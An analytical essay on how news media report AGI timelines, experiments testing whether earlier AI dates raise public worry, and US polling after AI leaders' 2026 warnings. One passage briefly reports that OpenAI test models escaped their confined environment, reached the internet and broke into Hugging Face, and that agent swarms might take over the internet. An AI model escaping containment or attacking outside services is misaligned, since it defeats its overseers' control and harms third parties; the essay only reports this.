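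Gizmodo's story also treats its two groups of forecasters differently, naming company leaders and giving the years they predict, but leaving the panel's experts anonymous and giving a percentage for them. To its credit, the story ends by noting that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2022, experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI won gold in July 2025. Anyone who read only the headline, which said that the average expert disagreed with the technology companies, would have missed this.

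### A year in the title

*AI 2027* was named for the year its team thought was the single most likely for the events it described, but their median dates were later. The title includes only that year, which made the scenario easy to remember but also gave readers good reason to think the team was predicting 2027.

The newspapers that mixed up Daniel Kokotajlo's old most likely year with newer medians in January 2026 also misattributed a forecast. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all implied that the forecast on the team's website was Kokotajlo's, when it used the estimates of his colleague Eli Lifland. Readers were therefore comparing Kokotajlo's most likely year with Lifland's median, and would naturally have taken the whole difference for a change of mind.

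A label in the top left corner of the website showed whose estimates were displayed. The team has since made Kokotajlo's estimates the default, which will probably prevent more errors than the label did.

The team has since changed its dates again. In November 2026 it forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, one of the central steps in the original scenario, would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Someone who last read about *AI 2027* in January would think the team had abandoned the year in the title, unaware that it had returned to 2027 for this step.

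Kokotajlo and his colleagues now update their forecasts every few months, as forecasters should when they get new evidence. News coverage of these updates is poor because small revisions are rarely worth a story and large ones can look like admissions of failure.

### AGI in the past tense

In March 2026, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had defined AGI as AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and had asked whether this might happen within five to twenty years (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Huang said it was possible now, then added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the podcast, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building NVIDIA at zero.

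Under other definitions, his answer would have been wrong or at least doubtful. Kahn describes several.

| Test for AGI | How AI had done by March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build a company worth $1 billion, even briefly (Fridman) | Already able to, in Huang's opinion |
| Match a well-educated adult across ten areas of thinking (a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety) | GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% |
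| Match the median adult in each of ten mental faculties (Google DeepMind) | Ahead in some, far behind in others |
| Generate at least $100 billion in profits (reported terms of a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft) | Nowhere near, as OpenAI was losing money |

Kahn's full headline includes both the claim and the problem with it, which is that nobody can agree on what AGI means. But the claim comes first, and Kahn notes that people on social media "breathlessly amplified" it. Kahn thinks Huang must have expected this. When Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, he had already said the same thing to Fridman six months earlier.

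Early in 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably be developed before the end of President Trump's term, and around the same time he called AGI "a very sloppy term". He has since said that AGI has already gone by. Meanwhile, Amodei still expected powerful AI to be at least a year or two away, and Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years.

A person who followed the news closely could therefore have heard, within about a year, that AGI had already arrived, was almost here, and was up to a decade away, each time from the head of a leading technology company. The speakers may disagree much less than it seems. Huang could accept Hassabis's date if he used Hassabis's definition, and Hassabis might agree that AI can briefly run a billion-dollar business. Without the definitions, readers can't tell whether the speakers disagree about AI's progress or only about what "AGI" means.

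Journalists can add to the confusion by writing only "AI". Nieman Lab's *"AI" discourse as misinformation* argues that this blurs the difference between AGI and generative AI, the technology that already writes text and makes images. In a story, "AI will transform work by 2030" might mean that a new kind of machine will arrive, or just that more people will use chatbots.

### Hype or neglect

Critics of AI journalism disagree about which way it errs. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen argues that the coverage is too close to companies. Besides the British research, which he helped carry out, he cites a Canadian report that found few critical voices in established news outlets, and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage with an emphasis on economics. He concludes that journalists often take claims about what AI can do, and might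 do in future, at face value.

*What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a close reading of British news by the same team as *An Industry-Led Debate*, describes how news coverage can create expectations of advanced AI even without giving a date. According to the article, journalists shape expectations partly through the sources they choose and the comparisons they make. The result is what it calls a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that together seem able to solve almost any problem. Someone who reads about AI treating cancer one day and delivering coffee the next may come to expect something like AGI, although no scientist in either story has predicted it.

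The evidence supports Nielsen more strongly on who gets quoted than on hype. Vicsek and colleagues found that disappointment with AI was more common than grand promises, which tended to fill only a sentence or two and to come from people developing the technology. Their sample predates ChatGPT. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a later study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, whose sample includes leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics had assumed, but a recurring message that AI's effects were unavoidable and their course uncertain. Magalhães thinks this message still helped technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to resist AI. Such coverage leads readers to expect AI without giving them a timeline for it.

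The studies of sources also mostly count stories about products, which may repeat a company's claims uncritically but are unlikely to contain a forecast for AGI. Company leaders probably do supply most of the AGI dates in the news, since they are famous, quotable and willing to name a year. But nobody has shown this, and the high share of industry sources in product stories is only weak evidence for it.

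Hashim makes the opposite complaint, that journalists have not taken AGI seriously enough. *The media reckons with AGI*, his set of predictions and advice for newsrooms in 2025, compares AGI with climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human activity was warming the planet. Hashim argues that journalists then gave sceptics equal space for decades, which led the public and politicians to take the problem less seriously. He says that most journalists now dismiss AGI as marketing, although people inside AI companies sincerely expect to build it soon and independent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think they could be right.

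Vicsek and colleagues' results fit Hashim's complaint well, at least for 2021 and 2022. Three of the most influential American newspapers hardly mentioned AGI, and only a few articles raised the possibility that AI might threaten human existence. Ryazanov and colleagues found that danger became a much more common theme after ChatGPT's release, so the neglect was probably less severe by the time Hashim wrote. But stories about danger can be about deepfakes or biased software, and more of them would not necessarily mean more attention to AGI.

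Cautious coverage is not a reliable sign that journalists take AGI seriously either. In Piper and Pearman's sample, which runs from January 2022 to September 2024, about 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in outlets from China, India and the Middle East. But North American coverage of other subjects was even more negative, at about 41% of articles. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely than others to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for their generally more negative tone.

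Hashim's comparison with climate change is weakest on dates. Giving equal space to both sides misleads readers when nearly all experts agree, but experts on AGI disagree by decades, so a story that quotes both an early and a late forecast describes expert opinion accurately. His stronger point is that journalists shouldn't wait for agreement before they cover a serious possibility. The United Nations' climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, two years after Hansen spoke, but the story was already important in 1988. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 20% chance of widely recognised AGI by 2039, which would justify a great deal of coverage even if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

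Hashim has a stake in this too. When he asked newsrooms to do more reporting on AI, he was grants director at Tarbell, which funds such reporting.

Nielsen and Hashim can both be right about what journalists do. A newspaper can fill its AI coverage with company sources and still ignore AGI if it mostly asks those sources about their products. Nielsen and Hashim disagree more about how much company insiders' beliefs should count. Hashim offers those beliefs as a reason to take early dates seriously, while Nielsen thinks journalists already accept too much of what companies say about the future. Researchers who publish on AI but have no company ties would be an obvious alternative source, and Hashim wants more academics in the news. But they would give reporters a wide range of dates, most of them with a probability attached, and headlines tend to omit both the range and the probabilities.

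## Does hearing an earlier date make people more worried?

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang found that earlier dates for AI's arrival did not generally make people more worried. They tested almost exactly whether readers of "AI by 2027" would be more worried than readers of "AI by 2047" if both stories described the same machines. That comparison concerns the effect of the year alone, which a headline can include while leaving out the forecast's probability and definition.

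### The same machines, three dates

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten a wide range of jobs, including those of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The texts dated this "transformative AI" to 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article in The Journal of Politics.

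Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated how worried they were about job loss and gave their views on policies including universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), money for retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

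Menon and Zhang found that reading about shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, or support for basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups that had read a text were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences still did not differ.

Comparing the three texts with one another isolates the effect of the date. The pooled result compares all three with the control group, so it also includes the effect of reading that machines may replace nurses and teachers, and it doesn't show that dates worry people. Concern rose in the pooled groups but did not generally rise as the date came nearer, so the list of threatened jobs probably raised concern more than the date did.

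According to UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* specifies that this was worry about losing a job within the next decade. This is puzzling, because someone who learns that advanced AI is thirty-six years away should worry less about the next ten years. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

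The significant result for 2060 could also be due to chance. Comparing three texts that have no effect with one control group still gives a more than one in ten chance of at least one false positive on a single question, and Menon and Zhang asked many questions. Finding a significant result for 2060 but not for 2026 also does not show that those two groups differed from each other.

The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the gap between two groups of that size has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. The researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of about eight points. Rating scales and statistical adjustments can make smaller gaps detectable, but the researchers could easily have missed a shift of three or four points.

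The press release makes the findings sound stronger and less consistent than the abstract does. Its headline is that people don't worry about losing their jobs to AI, but the experiment tested whether dates change how worried people are. Someone who was very worried before reading the text and just as worried afterwards would count towards the same result. The release also states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with its later statement about the 2060 group. ScienceBlog then wrote that Americans are "not losing sleep over it". The press release and news coverage thus lost the study's main distinction, much as happened with the health studies that Sumner and colleagues examined.

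### Why a nearer date might matter

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory. As *Psychological Distance and Mental Abstraction* explains, the theory proposes that people think more abstractly about distant things. Something can be distant because it is far off in time, far away in space, happening to other people, or unlikely to happen. For example, someone who plans to move house in five years may think about a fresh start, but a week before the move they are more likely to think about packing.

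Menon and Zhang did not find that worry and policy support were highest in the group that read "2026" and lowest in the group that read "2060", as the theory would predict. The theory suggests that a legal clerk who reads "2060" will think vaguely about a changing economy, while one who reads "2026" will think about her own job and mortgage. The 2026 group should then worry more if concrete thoughts are more worrying, and support policy more if worried people want the government to help.

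The theory covers only the link between how distant an event seems and how abstractly people think about it. Someone can picture losing her job in detail without worrying about it, perhaps because she plans to retire, and someone who does worry can still oppose a basic income. Menon and Zhang connect their results to other research in which making a risk feel closer did not necessarily raise support for policies against it. *No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences*, a 2022 paper by Zhang, makes a similar point about jobs.

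An earlier date may not make advanced AI feel closer, because an event can feel distant when it seems unlikely as well as when it is far off in time. For a reader who finds 2026 far-fetched, moving the date from 2060 to 2026 makes the event sooner but less likely, so it could feel about as distant as before. Finding no increase in worry is therefore weak evidence against construal level theory, though it is still evidence against the idea that early dates alarm people.

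### Messages that did change opinions

Other experiments show that people do change their minds about AI after reading something short. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, after registering their plans. Some participants read a three-paragraph speech by an invented politician, while a control group read no speech. An optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs. A pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons". A balanced version mentioned both possibilities and called the outcome uncertain. None of the speeches gave a date.

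In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic speech raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced speech raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic speech also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their views in their own words. Its effect on support ranged from 10.8 points in Italy to a statistically insignificant 2.7 in Germany, and was 6.3 in the United States.

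These effects may be larger than those a news story would produce. Every speech promised new policies, so participants had just read a politician's offer to intervene when they were asked whether politicians should. They also had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, so they may have read it more carefully than people usually read the news.

The pessimistic speech had less influence on what people were prepared to do. Battiston and colleagues offered participants a choice of three real petitions on Change.org, and the speech had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of them. The optimistic and balanced speeches reduced willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points. The study's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore fits only two of the three speeches. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition,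 but only about 3% went to the website and signed one.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. The groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or in which policies they preferred. The American presidential election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between, and either could have outweighed the effect of a short speech.

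In another experiment, by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, opinions stayed changed for at least several days. King's College London announced the work in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*. In February 2023, the researchers hired American workers on an online job platform to read eight expert comments and rate how positive or negative each was. The comments were mostly about AI's benefits, mostly about its risks, or about fashion, depending on the group. Four to seven days later, an apparently different employer asked the same workers whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols.

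Of the workers Margalit and Raviv had recruited, 1,502 completed this last survey. Compared with people who had read about fashion, those who had read about AI's benefits were 12 points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read about its risks were 8 points less likely. People who were initially sceptical of AI also became more favourable after reading about its benefits. Opinions on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed, perhaps because people were already firmly against it.

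Margalit and Raviv also told some workers that an algorithm, rather than a member of staff, had chosen their task. These workers were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on AI in government did not change. People can evidently resent AI's role in their own work without drawing conclusions about public policy.

Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes research in which more than 10,000 participants saw different accounts of AI's dangers. Accounts of future catastrophe raised their concern, but they were more concerned about present problems such as job loss, bias and disinformation.

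| What people read | What changed | What did not change |
|---|---|---|
| A date for AI that could replace many workers | Concern about unemployment, with all three dates pooled | Concern as the date came nearer, in general; support for policies |
| A speech about AI's harms or benefits for workers | Support for political intervention, immediately afterwards | Policy views two months later |
| Expert comments on AI's benefits or risks | Support for AI in some government decisions, days later | Support for AI in parole decisions |
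| An account of a future AI catastrophe | Concern about AI's dangers | People's greater concern about present harms |

The speeches and expert comments gave people a reason to be for or against AI, which a date alone does not. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may be pleased to hear that it will arrive in 2026, while someone who expects it to take her job will be alarmed, and the two reactions could cancel out in an average. Menon and Zhang's texts mentioned job loss, which should have limited this problem, but some readers may still have thought society as a whole would gain.

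The comparison between studies is only suggestive, because the researchers asked different people different questions. A single experiment could settle the matter by telling some people about a possible harm, some about a predicted date, some about both and some about neither. It would show whether adding a date to an already frightening warning makes people more worried.

### Disbelief, old news and other people's jobs

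If hearing an early date does not make people more worried, there are several possible reasons, with very different implications for anyone trying to inform the public.

Readers may not have believed the earlier date. In March 2024, a claim that AI would replace nurses and teachers by 2026 left less than three years for that to happen. Menon and Zhang did not test whether readers found the forecasts credible, but they did ask when people expected machines to take over jobs, which provides a partial check. If readers of the 2026 text had accepted its date, they should have given much earlier answers than readers of the 2060 text. According to UC Merced's press release, people who read about rapid progress predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but their views on when job losses would occur did not change meaningfully.

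This limits what the experiment can show. It is good evidence about what happens when people *hear* an early date, which is what a newspaper or a campaigner most needs to know, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they came to *believe* one.

A second possibility is that people already expected AGI by 2026. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that the median forecast for AGI in the 2023 AIMS survey was two years away. People who expected AGI in 2025 had no reason to become more worried on reading 2026. But reading 2060 should then have made them less worried, and the group that read it became more worried, if that result was real. AIMS also didn't define AGI, so its respondents may have meant something much weaker than machines that could replace a nurse.

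Some readers may dismiss 2026 as absurd because they think machines will never do their jobs, while others may be unmoved because they think machines could do them already. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask for each person's own date before and after showing the text, then look at the people for whom the date was both new and believable. Menon and Zhang surveyed people only once. Their control group shows what Americans expected on average without a text, but not what any particular reader expected before reading.

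The text may also have been too weak. Years of headlines, conversations at work and personal use of chatbots could change people in a way that a single text in a survey cannot. But a short text can change opinions for a few minutes, as Battiston and colleagues' three-paragraph speeches did. With groups of about 610 people, Menon and Zhang also had only about a two in three chance of detecting a 6.7-point rise in support for a policy, which is how much the pessimistic speech raised support for intervention.

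Finally, people may believe that AI threatens jobs in general but not their own. *Substance or Spectacle?*, published by the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, analyses a Pew survey in which nearly three in four workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers generally, but only one in three were concerned for themselves. Heavy users of AI were much more likely than light users to extend that general concern to themselves. Similarly, the speeches in Battiston and colleagues' study changed what people wanted politicians to do, but did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs.

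Menon and Zhang asked people about their own jobs and other people's, so their survey can show whether a date affected answers about one more than the other. But even if people did not connect the date to their own lives, that cannot explain why their support for policy did not change. Participants who read Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech became more supportive of intervention without becoming more afraid for themselves, which suggests that people can want help for others.

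Support for policies may have had little room to rise. Karger and colleagues' 2026 survey found that the public already supported retraining, a job guarantee and universal basic income, whereas experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining. Views on basic income also depend on what people think about taxes and work, and someone who opposes it on principle will oppose it whether advanced AI arrives in 2026 or 2060.

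An earlier date could make some policies less attractive. Retraining a legal clerk as an electrician takes years, so someone who believes AI will arrive in 2026 might reasonably conclude it is too late for retraining and support a basic income instead. She would see the matter as more urgent but support retraining less. Average support across policies, or even across people for one policy, can miss this kind of change.

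The assumption that later means worse may also be wrong. GovAI's *Trend across time*, a chapter of the report on the 2018 American survey, concludes that Americans do not expect labour market disruption to increase with time. If people think that computers have always destroyed some jobs and created others, and always will, the year a particular machine arrives will not seem very important to them.

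Of these explanations, disbelief seems the most likely to have mattered, because reading the texts barely changed when people expected job losses. It is also the most likely to have weakened since March 2024, as AI has improved greatly and the heads of some leading companies have announced that AGI is here. Americans may find "2028" much easier to believe today than they found "2026" then. The study needs to be repeated before anyone can assume that its result still holds.

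### Distant catastrophe or concrete harm

Some campaigners have already concluded that they should talk less about the end of the world. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages centred on human extinction have not led to sustained public action. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between an extinction scenario and their own lives.

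The second reason could also help explain why people dismiss early dates. When something doubles every few months, most of the growth comes at the end, so a person who expects steady progress will greatly overestimate how long it takes to reach a given level. If AI can do one hour of a programmer's work today and that doubles every six months, in three years it will be able to do 64 hours of work. Someone who expects it to add one hour every six months will predict seven, and a forecast of 64 will sound far-fetched to them.

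The case for campaigning on concrete harms depends on people caring more about them than about catastrophe, and on people being more likely to act after hearing about them. The experiments described by Neuroscience News support the first claim. They also suggest that catastrophe stories have an effect, and the article presents the findings as a challenge to the idea that such stories distract people from present harms. Campaigners may therefore not have to choose between the two subjects.

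Trippenbach and colleagues' argument from psychology and public opinion is not strong enough evidence for the claim about action. Extinction campaigns may have failed to mobilise people because of their message, or because they had too little money or too few local groups for worried people to join. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear about extinction or about concrete harms, then count how many took action.

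Battiston and colleagues did half of this, and the results are not encouraging for the theory. The pessimistic speech was about lost jobs and lower wages, which are among the most concrete of AI's harms, but it did not make people in general more willing to sign a petition. The main exception was people over 65, whose willingness to sign the pessimistic petition rose by 7.7 points. Most of them are presumably retired, so fear for their own jobs is probably not the reason. They were also one of a dozen subgroups in the analysis, so the rise could be chance. Nobody in the study read about extinction, so we can't tell from it which kind of warning works better.

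Trippenbach and his co-authors also have a professional interest in the question, since they work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They probably know more than most academics about which messages get people to turn up, but others can't easily check that knowledge.

### What a missed date might cost

Early dates could do harm later even if they do little to worry people now. If experts warn of AGI by 2026 and it does not come, people may pay less attention to a warning about 2029, even if that one turns out to be right. Careful forecasters may lose credibility too, because readers may remember that "the experts" were wrong but not which ones.

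Researchers have studied this effect mainly with warnings about other dangers, such as storms. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether missed AI dates make people distrust later ones. Menon and Zhang's results don't answer this question, because their participants may have disbelieved the 2026 date due to past false alarms or because it seemed implausible given what they saw at work.

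Storm warnings are an imperfect guide to how people react to AI forecasts. People find out within hours whether a storm has arrived, the same office issues the next warning, and everyone agrees on what a storm is. AI forecasts take years to check, and by then a different person may be making them under a different definition. When Elon Musk's date for AI smarter than any human passed, he already had a new one. Some people will have noticed, but many had probably forgotten the original date.

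News coverage also makes forecasters look wrong about predictions they never made. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of AGI by a certain year and the headline reports only the year, readers will think she was wrong when that year passes without AGI. Journalists could prevent some of this loss of credibility by reporting the probability with the year.

Giving later dates also carries risks. Most experts and superforecasters have recently underestimated AI's progress, and a public that had planned for 2060 would have good reason to be angry if advanced AI arrived in 2030. Forecasts that turn out too late may attract less attention than those that turn out too early. A newspaper can easily report that a predicted date has passed without the event, but when an event comes early, the coverage is about the event itself, and few stories look back at who had ruled it out. Forecasts that are too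 late still leave people less time to prepare.

Researchers could easily test whether missed forecasts reduce credibility. They could describe three forecasters, whose earlier dates for an AI milestone were right, several months too early and several years too early, and present the same new forecast from each. If trust fell only after the large misses, company leaders whose dates slip by months would lose little credibility. Menon and Zhang could also return to the people who read the 2026 text. That year is nearly over and nurses and teachers still have their jobs, so a follow-up could test whether those readers are now less willing to believe a new date than the people who read the 2060 text.

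## Did public concern rise when AI leaders sounded the alarm?

Menon and Zhang found that showing people an early date for AI in a survey did not generally make them more worried. But warnings outside a survey come from famous people who usually want something done, and the news repeats them for days. Such warnings filled the news in 2023 and again in September 2026, and pollsters had asked Americans about AI before both waves.

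### The alarm of 2023

ChatGPT's release brought AI prominent news coverage, and two open letters helped sustain it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement.

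In its AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute asks Americans whether AI may harm them personally, other people in the country or future generations. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that people felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, before the letters and the release of ChatGPT. But the institute ran no wave in 2022, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the letters and how much from ChatGPT, which many respondents had probably tried by 2023.

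Americans then became less negative about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports yearly polls run with Bentley University, in which the share of Americans who said that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Gallup's question is broader than the AIMS questions about threat, but if the letters did turn people against AI in general, the effect seems to have faded within two years. The share rose to 39% in 2026, and Gallup published that figure before the September warnings began.

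### One week in September

Company leaders had been urging more caution all summer. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Anthropic called in early June for the industry to slow or suspend development, and in late July Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. OpenAI had also revealed that models it was testing had escaped their confined environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code.

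On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Amodei published his essay four days later. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Musk replied "Dario is right", and Altman agreed.

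ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei also proposed a plan in the essay. He wanted outside evaluators to have offices, access badges and company laptops inside every leading laboratory, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. He also wanted the leading companies to agree on common safety standards, with help from democratic governments. He thought the most feasible agreement with rival governments such as China's would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, and the hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

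President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

Apart from its reach, this message differed from Menon and Zhang's texts in that it joined a near date to a request for action and came from someone building the technology. Critics suspected a commercial motive, as they had with the leaders' earlier dates. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who saw the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. The story opens with the nearer end of Amodei's range, "as little as six months", and gives the full range further down.

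Amodei gave a date for what rogue agents might do to the internet, and Coxon gave one for a possible catastrophe, but none of these dates was a forecast for AGI. A listener could have become much more frightened that week without changing her mind about when AI will match human workers. The poll questions that followed were about worry, pace and policy, so they can't show whether the public's timelines changed.

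### What pollsters asked afterwards

A Politico poll was among the first to appear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on September 16 that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) covered the poll under a much stronger headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people can judge a risk to be moderate without being terrified of it, as many do with car accidents. The word "now" also implies that they felt differently before, which a single poll can't show.

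Hendrix collected the wording of the larger polls on the pace of AI. Four of these polls came after the warnings and had margins of error between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points.

| Poll | Dates and sample | What pollsters asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18, 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
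| Quinnipiac | September 24–27, 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, move faster 5% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast", not fast enough or about right | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
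| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5, 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

CBS News and Quinnipiac asked American adults nearly the same question within two weeks, but 55% chose stopping or slowing AI development in the CBS News poll and 77% did in the Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac told people that stopping or slowing down would allow someone to check whether the systems were safe, but gave no reason for carrying on. CBS News gave no reason for any option. Wording probably explains much of the 22-point gap, since a week of news would rarely move opinion that far. Comparing one pollster's figure from before September with another's from afterwards therefore can't show a change in opinion.

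Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's March poll on AI reported no figure on human survival, so the two polls can't show whether this concern rose.

Comparing the 73% with earlier polls with different questions could suggest a false trend. In March, 80% of Americans told the same pollster that they were concerned about AI, but this does not show that concern later fell by seven points. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll from May and June in which 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. This does not show that fear nearly tripled over the summer, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could be very concerned about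 it and still not call it likely.

CBS News gives no earlier figure for its September question either. It had polled 2,064 adults in May, but the results it released cover jobs, government policy and the motives of AI companies (CBS News, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), AP-NORC's own account of its poll, also gives no earlier figure.

### The same question, before and after

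A few pollsters repeated their questions. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) tracks how many people feel angry about AI.

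| Answer | Earlier | 2026, before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| AI is moving too fast (Economist/YouGov) | – | 71% (May) | 71% (October) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup and Bentley) | 31% (2025) | 39% | – |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August) | – |

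Americans became more negative about AI, but all the rises in the table came before September. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good grew by eleven points in the year to March 2026, then stayed about the same through a summer of incidents and a week of public warnings.

Concern may have risen slightly between March and September. Given the two polls' combined margins of error, the change could have been anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. An increase as large as the previous year's is very unlikely.

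The question may also have been poorly suited to detecting the effect of these warnings. Amodei and Coxon spoke of rogue agents and human extinction, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life. Someone who came to fear that AI will kill everyone by 2030 could still expect it to be helpful in daily life until then, so the question might not detect an increase in fear of catastrophe.

The two Economist/YouGov figures are not directly comparable. The May poll covered all adults, while the October poll covered only registered voters. In October 7% answered "don't know", but the three answers published for May already add up to 100%. Leaving out the "don't know" answers in October raises the share who say "too quickly" from 71% to 76%, so the share may have risen by about five points or not at all. Either way, about seven in ten Americans thought AI was moving too fast four months before Amodei asked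 for a slowdown, so his request can't explain most of the 71%.

Polls on support for regulation can't show a trend either, because the three here asked different questions. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A year earlier, nearly three quarters of the people Bryson Gillette surveyed wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The public did, however, already want rules before Amodei's warning.

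Some evidence suggests that concern did rise. YouGov polled Americans for The Economist again on September 18–21, and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a real change in opinion. The article emphasises how serious people think AI's risks are, which is closer to what the leaders warned about than Quinnipiac's question on daily life. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in Britain too, after the same week's warnings. Fear of serious risks may therefore have risen in September while people's general opinion of AI hardly moved.

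### An average that hides two parties

A flat national figure can conceal groups moving in opposite directions. The Economist/YouGov polls suggest that this happened between May and October.

| Share who say AI is moving too fast | May | October |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 77% | 82% |
| Independents | 69% | 74% |
| Republicans | 68% | 59% |

The gap between the parties grew from 9 points to 23. Each party makes up only part of a poll's sample, so these figures are less certain than the national ones. If each poll reached about 450 Republicans, a nine-point fall among them would be only slightly larger than chance often produces. The widening gap is harder to attribute to chance, and other polls also found a large divide. In the September 18–21 poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. CBS News found that 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans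 wanted companies to stop or slow down.

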